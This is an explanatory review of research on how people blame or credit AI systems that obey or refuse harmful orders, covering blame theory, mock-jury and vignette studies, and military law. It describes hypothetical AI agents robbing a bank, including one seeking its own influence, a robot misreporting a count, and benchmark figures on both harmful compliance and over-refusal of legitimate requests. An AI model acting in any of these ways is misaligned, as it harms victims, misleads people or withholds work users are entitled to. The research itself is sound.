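# How People Assign Credit and Blame When AI Systems Obey or Refuse Harmful Orders

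## The parties, the judgments and how they are measured

People sometimes give AI systems harmful orders, meaning ones that would injure someone or break the law. The system either obeys or refuses. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists study how onlookers judge the system and the people and companies around it: whom they blame when harm follows, whom they praise when a refusal prevents it, and whom they would make pay. The field is young and borrows most of its concepts from older research on how people judge one another.

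Suppose a man tells an AI agent, a program that can carry out computer tasks with little supervision, to raise money quickly by breaking into bank accounts. In one version, the agent finds a hole in the bank's security and moves the money out. In the other, it refuses and no money is taken.

The machine is the agent, and the order-giver is the man who typed the instruction. The operator is whoever runs or supervises the system while it works. A man using his own subscription at home is both order-giver and operator, but if he gives the same order at work on his accounting firm's licence, the firm is the operator. The vendor is the company that built or supplied the agent. Some studies split the vendor into a developer, which trains the underlying model, and a deployer, which puts it into a product. The victims are the bank and its customers, though a court may find that they were careless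 too.

### Cause, blame, credit, punishment and legal fault

"Who is responsible for the break-in?" is several questions, and the same party can rate high on one and low on another. Causal responsibility is how far a party brought the loss about. Blame is the judgment that a party deserves criticism for it. The agent moved the money, but it did so on the man's orders. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants judged almost exactly this story and gave the machine 62 out of 100 for cause but only 47 for blame. Conversely, an order-giver whose agent refuses has caused no loss but can still be blamed for trying.

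Credit is the judgment that someone deserves praise, here for preventing harm by refusing. People might credit the machine or the vendor that trained it to refuse, but they are very unlikely to credit the man who gave the order.

People's willingness to punish does not always match their willingness to blame. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) showed participants a small robot that described a life-and-death choice and admitted it had chosen wrongly. Online, people seemed readier to punish an unemotional robot than to blame it. In the laboratory, with the robot in the room, participants were willing to do neither. Nobody had given the robot an order, so the finding applies to harmful orders only by analogy, but it is reason enough to ask about blame and punishment separately.

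Legal fault is the share of responsibility that a court or jury assigns to a party the law can hold liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught American mock jurors three tests for it: whether a careful party would have acted differently, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the party could have foreseen it. Under current American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. The agent in the bank case can therefore score high on cause, middling on blame and zero on legal fault. A vendor that skipped its security tests is only distantly connected to the theft but may still owe the most in damages.

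### The Path Model of Blame

The Path Model of Blame is the most useful account of how onlookers judge a harm. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) developed it in *A Theory of Blame* for judgments about people. They first distinguish blame from anger and from judgments of wrongness. People can be angry at anything, including the weather. A judgment of wrongness is about an act, and the speaker may leave it unexplained. Blame is directed at someone, and whoever blames is expected to explain why that party deserves it. The steps of the model are the grounds they would give.

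The onlooker first notices that something has violated a norm, in this case that the accounts are empty, and then asks whether an agent caused it. If a power surge wiped the records, people may be furious but have no one to blame. The agent must also be eligible for blame, meaning able to understand norms and adjust its conduct to them, which is why people excuse infants. Some participants hold that no machine can meet this condition and decline to judge machines morally, a response known as premise rejection.

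The onlooker next judges whether the act was intentional, and the step after that depends on the answer. According to Malle and his co-authors, people ordinarily think of an intentional act as involving desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. The order-giver in the bank case has at least the first three. If the act was intentional, the onlooker considers the reasons for it. Greed or revenge adds to the blame, self-defence or a greater good reduces it, and a full justification leaves very little.

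For an unintentional harm, blame depends instead on whether the party had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. Obligation tends to grow with a person's position in a hierarchy. Capacity includes being able both to foresee the event and to stop it. The vendor falls into this category because it did not want the bank robbed. But suppose its engineers had watched the agent probe banking systems during testing and the company released the product anyway. The vendor would then have had both the obligation and the capacity, and the model predicts substantial blame.

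AI systems fit the model awkwardly. Onlookers who think a system acted intentionally will ask for its reasons, and the only one available is that a user told it to. Those who think it had no intentions will ask whether it should and could have prevented the loss. In both cases, it matters that AI systems can refuse.

Malle and colleagues treat this sequence as a default that people shorten when the facts are obvious. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* disputes that the sequence runs in only one direction, arguing that judgments of blame and cause influence each other as people imagine how things might have gone otherwise. So if participants rate a party high on both cause and blame, researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone which judgment produced the other.

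Nguyen and colleagues tested the model by turning its steps into yes-or-no questions about the victims, users and deployers in four stories of accidental harm involving generative AI, then comparing jurors' answers with the fault they assigned. Among parties that jurors thought had contributed to the harm unintentionally, the party with more answers against it on obligation and capacity received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, versus about 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. Under the model, parties with identical answers should receive similar shares, but their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. So the model ranks parties well but predicts the size of the differences between them poorly. None of the stories involved obedience to a harmful order, and the comparison left out the AI itself.

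### Four combinations of order and response

An order can be harmful or legitimate, and the machine can comply or refuse. For example, an order to attack a bank's systems may be harmful, but it may also be legitimate, because banks hire people to do this and report the weak points.

| | The machine complies | The machine refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful order:** rob the accounts | Customers lose money; onlookers divide the blame | No loss; possible credit for the refusal, and blame for the man who tried |
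| **Legitimate order:** test the bank's security at its own request | Useful work gets done; little to judge | Useful work goes undone; possible blame for disobedience |

The technical steps in the two rows may be identical, but the bank gave permission in only one. The machine may have no way to check this, and people who read about the case afterwards know more than it did. Few experiments place a machine in the upper right cell with a plainly unlawful order, so much of what researchers can say about credit for refusal comes from related situations.

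### Orders that a soldier must refuse

The law already covers when human soldiers must refuse an order. Soldiers must ordinarily obey, and in Britain disobeying a lawful command can bring up to ten years in prison. But under customary international law, which binds armed forces whether or not their state has signed a given treaty, every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, as Grimal and Pollard explain in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021).

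"Manifestly" means that a person of ordinary understanding would immediately recognise the act as criminal. Such acts are mostly war crimes; Canadian doctrine gives the examples of beating a detainee and mistreating someone who has surrendered. The threshold is deliberately easy to apply, because most soldiers are not lawyers and cannot assess the legality of every order. A soldier who carries out such an order is personally criminally responsible, and having followed orders is no defence if the soldier knew or should have known that the act was unlawful.

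States differ on which orders a soldier should refuse. Under American and British rules, this depends almost entirely on whether the order is lawful. German soldiers should also not execute an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. First Lieutenant Watada, an American officer, refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war itself was illegal. He could not persuade a military court, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. Legal protection for soldiers who refuse orders has also developed more slowly than the duty to refuse. A draft treaty article of 1973 would have barred states from punishing anyone who refused to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but it did not win the two-thirds majority it needed.

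Grimal and Pollard think future military machines, like soldiers, should refuse unlawful orders. They go further than the rule for soldiers by proposing that a machine should also reject a lawful order if it detects human error behind it, such as a wish for revenge. That proposal extends to the bottom row of the table, where refusal is much harder to defend. When a soldier obeys a criminal order, he or she shares the guilt with the commander, and a court can punish both. A court cannot punish a machine for obeying, however it is programmed, so either the people and companies around it answer for the whole harm or nobody answers for part of it. Scholars call the second outcome an accountability gap.

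### What current systems do with such orders

Chatbots mostly refuse when asked outright for help with a war crime. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 a set of 322 requests that each broke a rule of the law of war. The models refused between 89% and 100% of the requests. They differed far more in how often they explained their refusals. One did so in 8% of cases and another in 80%.

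*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that a high refusal rate on blatant violations may reveal little about legal risk in practice, because real conflict also has grey zones. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid the legal problem inside 136 tactical scenarios drawn from real wars. The strongest closed models largely stayed within the law, while models small enough to run on field equipment broke it at rates approaching 70%.

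Models refuse less consistently outside the military setting. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 49 hazardous tasks, and the models refused between 24% and 59% of them. Many of the remaining responses were partial. In 53% of cases, GPT-5 fulfilled the outer parts of a request but withheld the core, which fits neither column of the table above. Refusal rates also vary widely with the type of harm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the models declined about 95% of requests involving violent crime and 47% of those seeking specialised advice. Access to tools makes refusal less likely. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and all of them let more harmful requests through when they had tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. This result is relevant to the bank case because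 an agent would need tools to carry out the robbery.

Models also refuse requests they should fulfill. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports outright refusal rates as high as 98.2% on legitimate questions written by US Army veterans. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. Any public judgment of machines that refuse will therefore have to cover many refusals that prevented no harm.

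### How researchers measure the judgments

Nearly all the evidence comes from vignettes, short stories that fix who did what. Researchers change one fact, show each version to a different group of readers and compare the answers. This method isolates causes well, but readers are told facts that would be in dispute after a real incident, such as exactly what the user asked for, and they have nothing at stake when they judge. Lee and colleagues found a gap between online and laboratory participants, which suggests that judgments made on a screen may change when people deal with the machine itself.

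The two most common answer formats, separate ratings and fault percentages, can give opposite impressions of the same opinion. In Carro and Lagnado, each party gets separate ratings from 0 to 100 for cause, for blame and for how far it could have foreseen the harm. In Nguyen and colleagues, jurors assign fault percentages by dividing 100 points among the parties.

In one version of the bank robbery, the agent empties a few savings accounts. In another, it empties a hospital's payroll account, and the vendor had ignored a warning that this could happen. The figures below are invented, and the percentages are the ratings rescaled to total 100.

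| Invented figures | Order-giver | Machine | Vendor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings accounts, separate ratings | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 |
| Hospital payroll, separate ratings | 85 | 50 | 75 | 210 |
| Savings accounts, percentages | 53 | 27 | 20 | 100 |
| Hospital payroll, percentages | 40 | 24 | 36 | 100 |

Every party's blame rating is higher in the second story, including the order-giver's, but his percentage share of the blame drops from 53 to 40. His share drops because the shares must add up to a fixed total, not because the vendor's negligence partly excused him. One party's share can grow only if another's shrinks, so just adding the machine to the list of parties can shrink the humans' shares.

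Percentages suit questions about money, because a court has to divide one sum, but they are a bad way to look for an accountability gap. Jurors must assign all 100 points even if they think nobody did anything very wrong, so only separate ratings can show that every party received little blame.

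## Whether people treat a machine as something that can be blamed

Under the Path Model, people blame only parties they consider eligible for blame. Someone who thinks no machine can be eligible will ignore the agent that robbed the bank and judge only the people and companies around it. In experiments since 2012, a large share of participants have blamed the machine, though many philosophers expected almost no one to do so.

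### The robot that withheld a prize

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports an early experiment in which 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie made small talk, discussed bonsai trees and asked for help moving a ball, so that the students would get used to dealing with it socially. It then offered each student $20 for finding seven items in the room within two minutes. Every student found at least seven, but Robovie said they had found only five and withheld the prize.

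The University of Washington, where several of the researchers worked, reports that most students argued with the robot and some accused it of lying or cheating. Ackerman quotes one of the robot's replies in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*: "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." The robot appeared autonomous, but a hidden researcher controlled it from another room.

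A 50-minute interview followed, using the questions listed in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013). The interviewers asked students whether Robovie was a living being, a technology or something in between, and whether it could think, have feelings, be embarrassed or be a friend. They also asked whether it would be all right to own or sell Robovie, whether it should vote, and whether it had free will. They asked similar questions about a vending machine and a human being, and had students rate, from 1 to 7, how responsible and how accountable the human, the robot and the vending machine would be.

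Of the 40 students, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a human but more than they would a vending machine. They do not seem to have had a settled view of what the robot was. Half thought it was conscious and about 30% thought it had emotions, according to Ackerman, while about three-quarters said it could be forgiven for a transgression. That is more than held it accountable, which is odd if forgiveness presupposes blame.

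The sample was small, and the robot's conversational skill came from the person operating it. That was a form of cheating in 2012, but a current chatbot could hold the same conversation unaided, which makes the result more relevant now. Nobody had told Robovie to miscount, which is a more serious limitation for understanding harmful orders. The rating scales also left out the people who had built and programmed the robot, so students who blamed them could not record that view.

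### Knowledge, desire and the guilty mind

The students in the Robovie study blamed a machine, but their ratings do not show what they thought it had done wrong. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which is a mental state that makes a harmful act culpable, such as intending the harm, knowing it will follow or recklessly risking it. A farmer who unknowingly poisons a well does the same damage as one who does it knowingly, but only the second has a guilty mind in this sense.

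Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people attribute such states to machines. They gave 513 Americans a story about a potato farm where "Jarvis" spreads a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and knew about the pollution in only some versions. Many local people fell seriously ill if the season was dry, but nobody did if it was rainy. Each participant read one of the 12 versions and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

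Participants judged the action about equally wrong whoever performed it. They also attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to the human, the company and the robot. Blame depended heavily on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and only slightly on the type of agent. The robot received somewhat less blame than the human or the company, mainly when people fell ill.

People can say that a car "wants" to turn left without believing that it has wishes, so Stuart and Kneer then checked whether participants literally meant that the robot knew something. Participants rated four phrasings on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" in scare quotes, Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. If they had meant the robot's knowledge only as a figure of speech, they should have preferred the more cautious phrasings for it, but they did not. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute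 real knowledge to the robot.

That conclusion is too strong, because the story stated that Jarvis knew. A participant could agree with all four phrasings just by accepting the text, and nobody had to choose between the phrasings. The company's ratings are also a reason for caution, since people readily say that a company knew about a defect, but few think that the company has a mind over and above its staff. The robot's similar scores may mean that participants treated it as they treat a company.

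In a companion experiment, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 people that a robot was aware of a 20% chance of pollution, but varied what the robot could understand. The simplest robot had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. A more capable one had those concepts, could converse and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking, an ability known as theory of mind. The most capable one also had something like emotions. Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was endangering people, which shows that they were not simply repeating the text, and they blamed it less. Adding emotions made no further difference. Kneer and Stuart identify theory of mind as the threshold for blame, but the simplest robot lacked both theory of mind and the concept of human health, while the other two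 had both, so either could explain the increase in blame.

In the first experiment, participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that once there are victims, people want a human who can answer for the damage, and so become less willing to let a robot take the blame. If so, people would blame machines less in the very cases where blaming them could do most to shield the humans responsible. But the effect was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the pollution, and not significant when it did not. The companion experiment found no clear effect of the outcome on blame for the robot.

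### Perceived mind and who loses blame

If people blame a machine more when they see a mind in it, a vendor could perhaps draw blame away from itself by giving its product a name and a personality. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this in three studies based on real failures, none of which involved a harmful order. The failures included photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and an algorithm that put senior staff ahead of front-line doctors for vaccines.

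In the first study, 180 participants rated how much mind each AI had and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned the AI about 8% of the responsibility. For each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, participants gave the AI roughly four percentage points more and the company about three points less. The other two studies varied perceived mind by describing the AI to some participants as a plain algorithm and to others as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog, or Tony, who plays the guitar.

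| Joo's experiments | Plain AI | AI with a personality |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, separate ratings from 1 to 7: blame for the AI | 2.36 | 3.03 |
| Tay, separate ratings from 1 to 7: blame for the company | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Tony, shares of 100%: the AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Tony, shares of 100%: the company | 29.5% | 23.2% |

Blame for the AI rose in both experiments. Blame for the company fell only when the shares had to add up to 100%. When participants rated each party separately, it rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. The drop may therefore come only from the fixed total, so it is weak evidence that people excused the company. The programmer's share did not fall in any of the studies. The Tony results are also fragile, since they pass the usual significance threshold only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The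 sounder conclusion is that a human-like AI attracts more blame, but it remains unproven that this reduces blame for any human or company.

Kneer and Stuart report a similar shift from the robot's owner to the robot. Their participants rated the farming company separately, so a lower rating for the robot did not automatically raise the company's. They thought the company had acted more wrongly when it put the simplest robot in charge of the fields, but the difference in blame fell just short of significance. Participants may also have judged the company more harshly simply because it deserved more blame, since handing a field of toxic fertiliser to a machine with no concept of human health is more careless than handing it to one that has the concept.

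The mock-jury study casts some doubt on the importance of perceived mind. Nguyen and colleagues found that 36% of their American jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. At the end, the jurors rated how well the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how much those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The two ratings correlated only weakly with fault for the AI, at 0.12 and 0.11 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The corresponding correlations in Joo's first study were 0.36 and 0.39.

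The two results are compatible because Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI in general. A person can think that chatbots have no inner life and still be impressed by a particular agent that plans a theft. The jurors had also just learned legal tests such as lack of care, which require no feelings. Two-thirds of them gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Many of those jurors still blamed an AI, so people don't have to believe a machine has feelings to blame it.

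### People who reject the premise

Some participants reject the premise that a machine can be blamed, and how researchers handle their answers can change a study's result. Stuart and Kneer report that about 60–70% of participants across several experiments by Malle and his co-authors felt comfortable blaming artificial agents, which leaves a large minority who did not.

How researchers handle that minority can reverse a study's result, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people judge the AI agent that robbed the bank, and another 100 judge a human employee who did the same thing. The employee's average blame is 60 out of 100. Of the agent's judges, 40 reject the premise and enter zero, and the other 60 give it an average of 70. If the researchers keep everyone, the agent's average is 42, and people appear to blame machines less than humans. If they exclude the 40 who rejected the premise,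 the average is 70, and people appear to blame machines more.

Both averages are correct, but the 42 describes the public, including people who think the question is confused, while the 70 describes only those who accept that a machine can be a moral agent. Reporting the 70 as what "people" think would be a mistake. Excluding those who reject the idea also makes the comparison with the human less fair, because nobody is excluded from that group for doubting that employees can be blamed. Those who remain in the machine group may differ from the others in age, knowledge of computers or how readily they blame anyone.

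Keeping every participant in the analysis also makes zeros ambiguous, since a zero can mean that the machine is innocent or that it is not the sort of thing that could be guilty. Some answer formats hide rejection of the premise that a machine can be blamed. Joo describes the range for each party's share as 1% to 100%, so a participant who wanted to give the AI nothing may have had no way to do it. Stuart and Kneer excluded people for inattention or for answering too fast, and report no exclusions for rejecting the premise. The simplest remedy is to offer "this cannot be blamed" as a separate answer and report how many people choose it alongside the average for everyone else.

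### What a rating of 47 can mean

In Carro and Lagnado's version of the bank story, participants gave the machine an average blame rating of 47 out of 100. That average is hard to interpret, partly because some participants may have rejected the premise that a machine can be blamed. If half had answered 0 and half 94, the average would still be 47, even though nobody gave a rating close to it. Even a participant who answered 47 could have meant several things.

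The number could reflect moral criticism, milder than a human thief would get, or a judgement about causes, as when someone who is late blames the traffic. The evidence counts against a purely causal reading. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the same machine higher for cause than for blame, so they were not using the two words interchangeably. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, all three robots spread the same fertiliser with the same results, so they should have received similar blame if "blame" meant only "cause". The robot that did not understand human health received much less blame than the others.

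People may also use "the AI" as shorthand for whoever made it, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. One of the Robovie students, explaining the robot's limits, called a failing "more the fault of his technology". One mock juror gave an AI system 35% of the fault for deleting a company's files, then added that it could do so only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Another gave the AI 65% because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on the deployer. The first juror was partly criticising a company, but the second seems to have meant the machine itself.

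If people blamed the AI only as shorthand for blaming its makers, that blame should disappear when the makers are also listed, and it should pass to the makers when the AI is taken off the list. Joo's 8% suggests that little blame for the AI remains when participants can name the programmer and the company. But when Nguyen and colleagues told jurors that the law could not hold the AI at fault, many who had blamed it moved part of its share to the user or the victim. The rating of 47 therefore most likely combines moral blame with misdirected criticism of a company, but the rating alone cannot show how much of each. Asking participants for their reasons, as the Robovie interviews did, can begin to separate the two.

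### Whether machines deserve blame

None of these results shows that people are right to blame machines. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews the experiments and finds that people seem to react to harmful machines with the same anger and blame they direct at humans, but it explicitly leaves open whether these attitudes are appropriate. Proof that blaming machines is confused would not stop people from doing it, and public anger at an AI can affect the companies around it whether or not the anger is justified.

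People who argue against blaming machines usually say that an agent deserves blame only if it controls what it does, understands why it is wrong, and can answer or suffer for it. They say that machines meet none of these conditions and that engineers gave them their goals. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) base their argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* on the point about goals. They accept for the sake of argument that a robot might one day have every capacity a moral agent needs, but argue that its history would still disqualify it, because other agents designed its values and it cannot shed them. They compare it to a person who is not responsible for acting on bad values because someone manipulated them into having those values.

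*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) replies with an example of two taxi drivers. Travis is a human who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same single goal, and it makes the same calculation and runs the man over too. Travis's act shows that he is ruthless, and disapproving of him is a fitting response. The paper argues that the same holds for Tesber.

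They claim only that Tesber is blameworthy in what philosophers call the attributability sense, meaning that its conduct shows something bad about what it cares about, so a negative judgment of it is accurate. They adopt a theory on which conduct shows this if it results from a desire for something bad or from the lack of a desire for something good. On several leading theories, a desire is a disposition to act in certain ways or a state of a system that learns from rewards, and machines can have both. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people. It would have stopped if it had that desire, so the lack of that desire explains the death.

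The reply deals well with the point about engineered goals. Travis may be ruthless because of a terrible childhood or because neuroscientists tampered with his brain. That might make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. By the same reasoning, the origin of Tesber's ruthlessness does not make it false to call Tesber ruthless. Hakli and Mäkelä's objection still applies to anyone who says that a machine deserves to suffer for what it did, but Altehenger and colleagues do not claim this.

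A machine's lack of control over its values is a weaker objection to blaming it than it seems. Nobody chooses all the influences that formed their character, so requiring agents to control the source of their values would excuse most humans too. A more modest requirement is that the agent could have acted differently if it had cared about different things. Tesber meets this requirement, and so does an agent that refuses some harmful orders and carries out others.

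The reply is weaker on understanding. Toddlers and dogs also lack a desire to avoid killing, and few people would call them ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a missing desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had it. Biology rules that out for a dog, whereas Tesber's designers could have built the desire in or let it learn one. But this answer makes Tesber's guilt depend on how easily its designers could have done better, which sounds more like a reason to blame the designers. Altehenger and colleagues also say they could accept blameworthy toddlers, given how little their sense of the word implies, though many readers will take that as a sign that their sense of the word implies too little.

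The demand that a blameworthy agent be able to answer or suffer combines two requirements. A chatbot can produce an explanation or an apology on request, and some philosophers think machines can be answerable in a meaningful sense. But if the point of blame is to make a wrongdoer feel remorse or suffer a penalty, blaming a machine is pointless unless it can feel, and no one has shown that it can. Blame also has other uses. By disapproving of Tesber in public, people can protest against the killing, show a commitment to the rule it broke and start an argument about how taxis should behave. These uses do not require Tesber to feel anything, but they do not show that it is guilty either, since people could protest just as usefully against an innocent machine.

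The argument against blaming machines works against punishing them or expecting remorse, but it is much less convincing against the judgment that a machine acted ruthlessly. It seems reasonable to extend that judgment to harmful orders, even though Tesber was pursuing its own standing goal and the agent in the bank case was pursuing a user's. An agent that will rob anyone on request shows indifference to its victims, much like a soldier who carries out a plainly criminal order. On the same theory, a machine that refused out of concern for the victims would deserve praise.

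Calling the machine ruthless does not make the person who gave the order less greedy or the vendor less careless. Even if it is fitting to disapprove of what Tesber did, Tesber cannot pay the dead man's family. Altehenger and colleagues say that society would still need ways to deter unsafe AI and compensate its victims.

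## When the machine obeys: dividing blame between order-giver and machine

When a machine obeys a harmful order, onlookers have to judge both the machine and whoever gave the order. In the bank case, the AI agent received a blame rating of 47 out of 100, which is low for emptying hundreds of accounts. People may have blamed the agent less because it is a machine, or because it was following orders. Research on humans who obey harmful orders helps to separate these explanations, because it shows how much obedience reduces blame when everyone involved is human.

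### The My Lai polls

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Kelman and Hamilton trace the orders down the chain of command in *The My Lai Massacre*, the first chapter of their book *Crimes of Obedience* (1989). The officers who planned the operation apparently put nothing in writing, and it is still unclear whether any of them meant civilians to die. Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, shot groups of captured villagers and told his men to do the same. Some obeyed, one of them in tears, and others refused.

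Calley told his court-martial that he had carried out his captain's orders. The judge instructed the jury that a soldier is "obliged to respond, not as a machine, but as a person", and that a manifestly unlawful order is no excuse. The jury convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people, the only conviction for the My Lai massacre.

The verdict was very unpopular. In a Gallup poll of 522 adults, which Digital History reproduces, 11% approved of it. Only 15% objected because they thought no crime had taken place. Another 56% objected because many others shared the responsibility, and 70% thought Calley was a scapegoat for people above him. In a Harris poll of 1,600 adults, also on Digital History, 65% disagreed with the guilty verdict and 24% agreed with it. In a third poll, which Famous Trials reproduces, 51% wanted President Nixon to free Calley and 28% wanted a much shorter sentence.

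Most of these people apparently thought that superiors should share the blame, not that a soldier who obeys is innocent. However, the Gallup question offered only two reasons for disapproving, so anyone who thought that soldiers have to obey had to pick one that did not quite fit or volunteer another.

Kelman and Hamilton surveyed 990 American adults in 1971. A majority disapproved of putting Calley on trial, and half said they would have obeyed orders in his situation, according to Isenman's (1990) review of the book, also titled *Crimes of Obedience*. In a second survey in 1976, majorities approved of the trial and said they would have refused to shoot. Isenman treats this as a change in public attitudes. But *The Social Psychology of Authority* (Tyler, 1990) describes the second group as Bostonians, so some of the change may only reflect differences between Boston and the country as a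 whole.

Kelman and Hamilton divided survey respondents by whether they held subordinates responsible for crimes committed under orders. Isenman reports that those who did mainly blamed the subordinates, while those who accepted obedience as an excuse still assigned blame, mainly to the superiors at the top. People who thought that they too would have fired were especially likely to accept the excuse. Education was the best predictor of who rejected it, although Tyler points out that Kelman and Hamilton's theory explained very little of the variation in people's views.

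### How much an order excuses

Polls about Calley's trial cannot show how much an order changes people's judgments of responsibility, because nobody asked the public to judge him as if he had acted on his own initiative. Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, made that comparison with stories about companies. They surveyed about 600 people in each of three cities: Washington, Moscow and Tokyo. In one story, the foreman of a fertiliser factory dumps waste into a river and people downstream fall ill. Some respondents heard that this was the foreman's own idea, and others that the plant manager had told him to do it. Respondents then rated the foreman's responsibility from 0 to 100.

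| Responsibility of a subordinate | Acted on his own | Obeyed an order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory foreman, Washington | 92 | 73 | 19 |
| Factory foreman, Moscow | 88 | 64 | 24 |
| Factory foreman, Tokyo | 85 | 58 | 26 |
| Car engineer who skimped on safety tests, Washington | 70 | 45 | 26 |
| Laboratory technician who skimped on drug tests, Washington | 81 | 55 | 26 |

Across these three stories and three cities, an order reduced a subordinate's responsibility by 19 to 37 points. It made little difference in a fourth story, about a reporter who suppressed news of pollution. Hamilton and Sanders suggest that people expect professionals to use their own judgment even when a boss gives them an order.

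Following orders also excused managers less. In Washington, the factory manager's responsibility fell only from 90 to 85 when he was following instructions from above. But the vice president had told him to save money, and he decided to dump the waste, whereas the foreman's order was specifically to dump it. People may have excused the manager less because of his rank, or because nobody had told him to commit the offence. The second possibility is more relevant to AI agents, which often receive a goal and work out how to achieve it.

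### Hired attackers and other executors

*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) asked people to judge both an order-giver and the person who carried out the order. In the story, adapted from an English murder case, Adam finds Ben online and gives him specific instructions for attacking a woman. Ben attacks her and she dies. Ninety British participants gave Ben 91 out of 100 for blame and Adam 83. They also thought Ben had done more to cause the death and deserved more punishment.

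The gap in blame is not very robust. It was not significant in a second study with 99 participants, and in a third, with 136, it depended on what Adam had wanted. Both men received blame ratings of about 92 if Adam had told Ben to kill Veronica, but if he had told Ben only to rough her up, Adam received 85 and Ben 94. Ben's intention did not affect the difference in blame between them.

In other experiments, participants put more of the responsibility on whoever started things off. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* reports four experiments, with a total of 1,777 participants, in which people traced a chain of human actions back to its start and blamed the person who began it. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about an oil spill from a faulty rig and judged the company that made the decisions about the rig more responsible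 than the company that installed it. People evidently don't follow a fixed rule of blaming the first or the last link in a chain most.

The installer and the factory foreman were doing their jobs, while Ben took on a crime he was free to turn down. That may be why the order did so little to reduce his blame, which people still rated at 91.

### Ordering an AI to rob a bank

Carro and Lagnado replaced the person carrying out the order with a machine. In their stories, a man named Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, and hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank are later found empty, with millions of dollars lost. Participants rated Henry and the AI for cause, blame and foresight, and estimated how likely the loss would have been without each of them.

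In the first study, 50 participants read a single story in which Henry asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself that hacking the bank is the best way. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Henry's at 45. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

The second study divided about 160 people among three versions. In the first, Henry explicitly tells the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the second, he makes the same vague request as before. In the third, he tells the AI about his political ideas and his wish to fund a campaign but requests nothing. The AI robs the bank because it concludes that money would increase its own influence.

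| What Henry did | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI | Foresight: Henry | Foresight: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| Asked for money | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| Talked about his plans | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

The AI broke into the same bank every time, but participants blamed Henry 37 points more when he ordered the hack than when he asked only for money, and blamed the AI 27 points less. They rated the two separately, so higher blame for Henry did not have to mean lower blame for the AI. When Henry ordered the hack, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI, but they still rated him as more of a cause.

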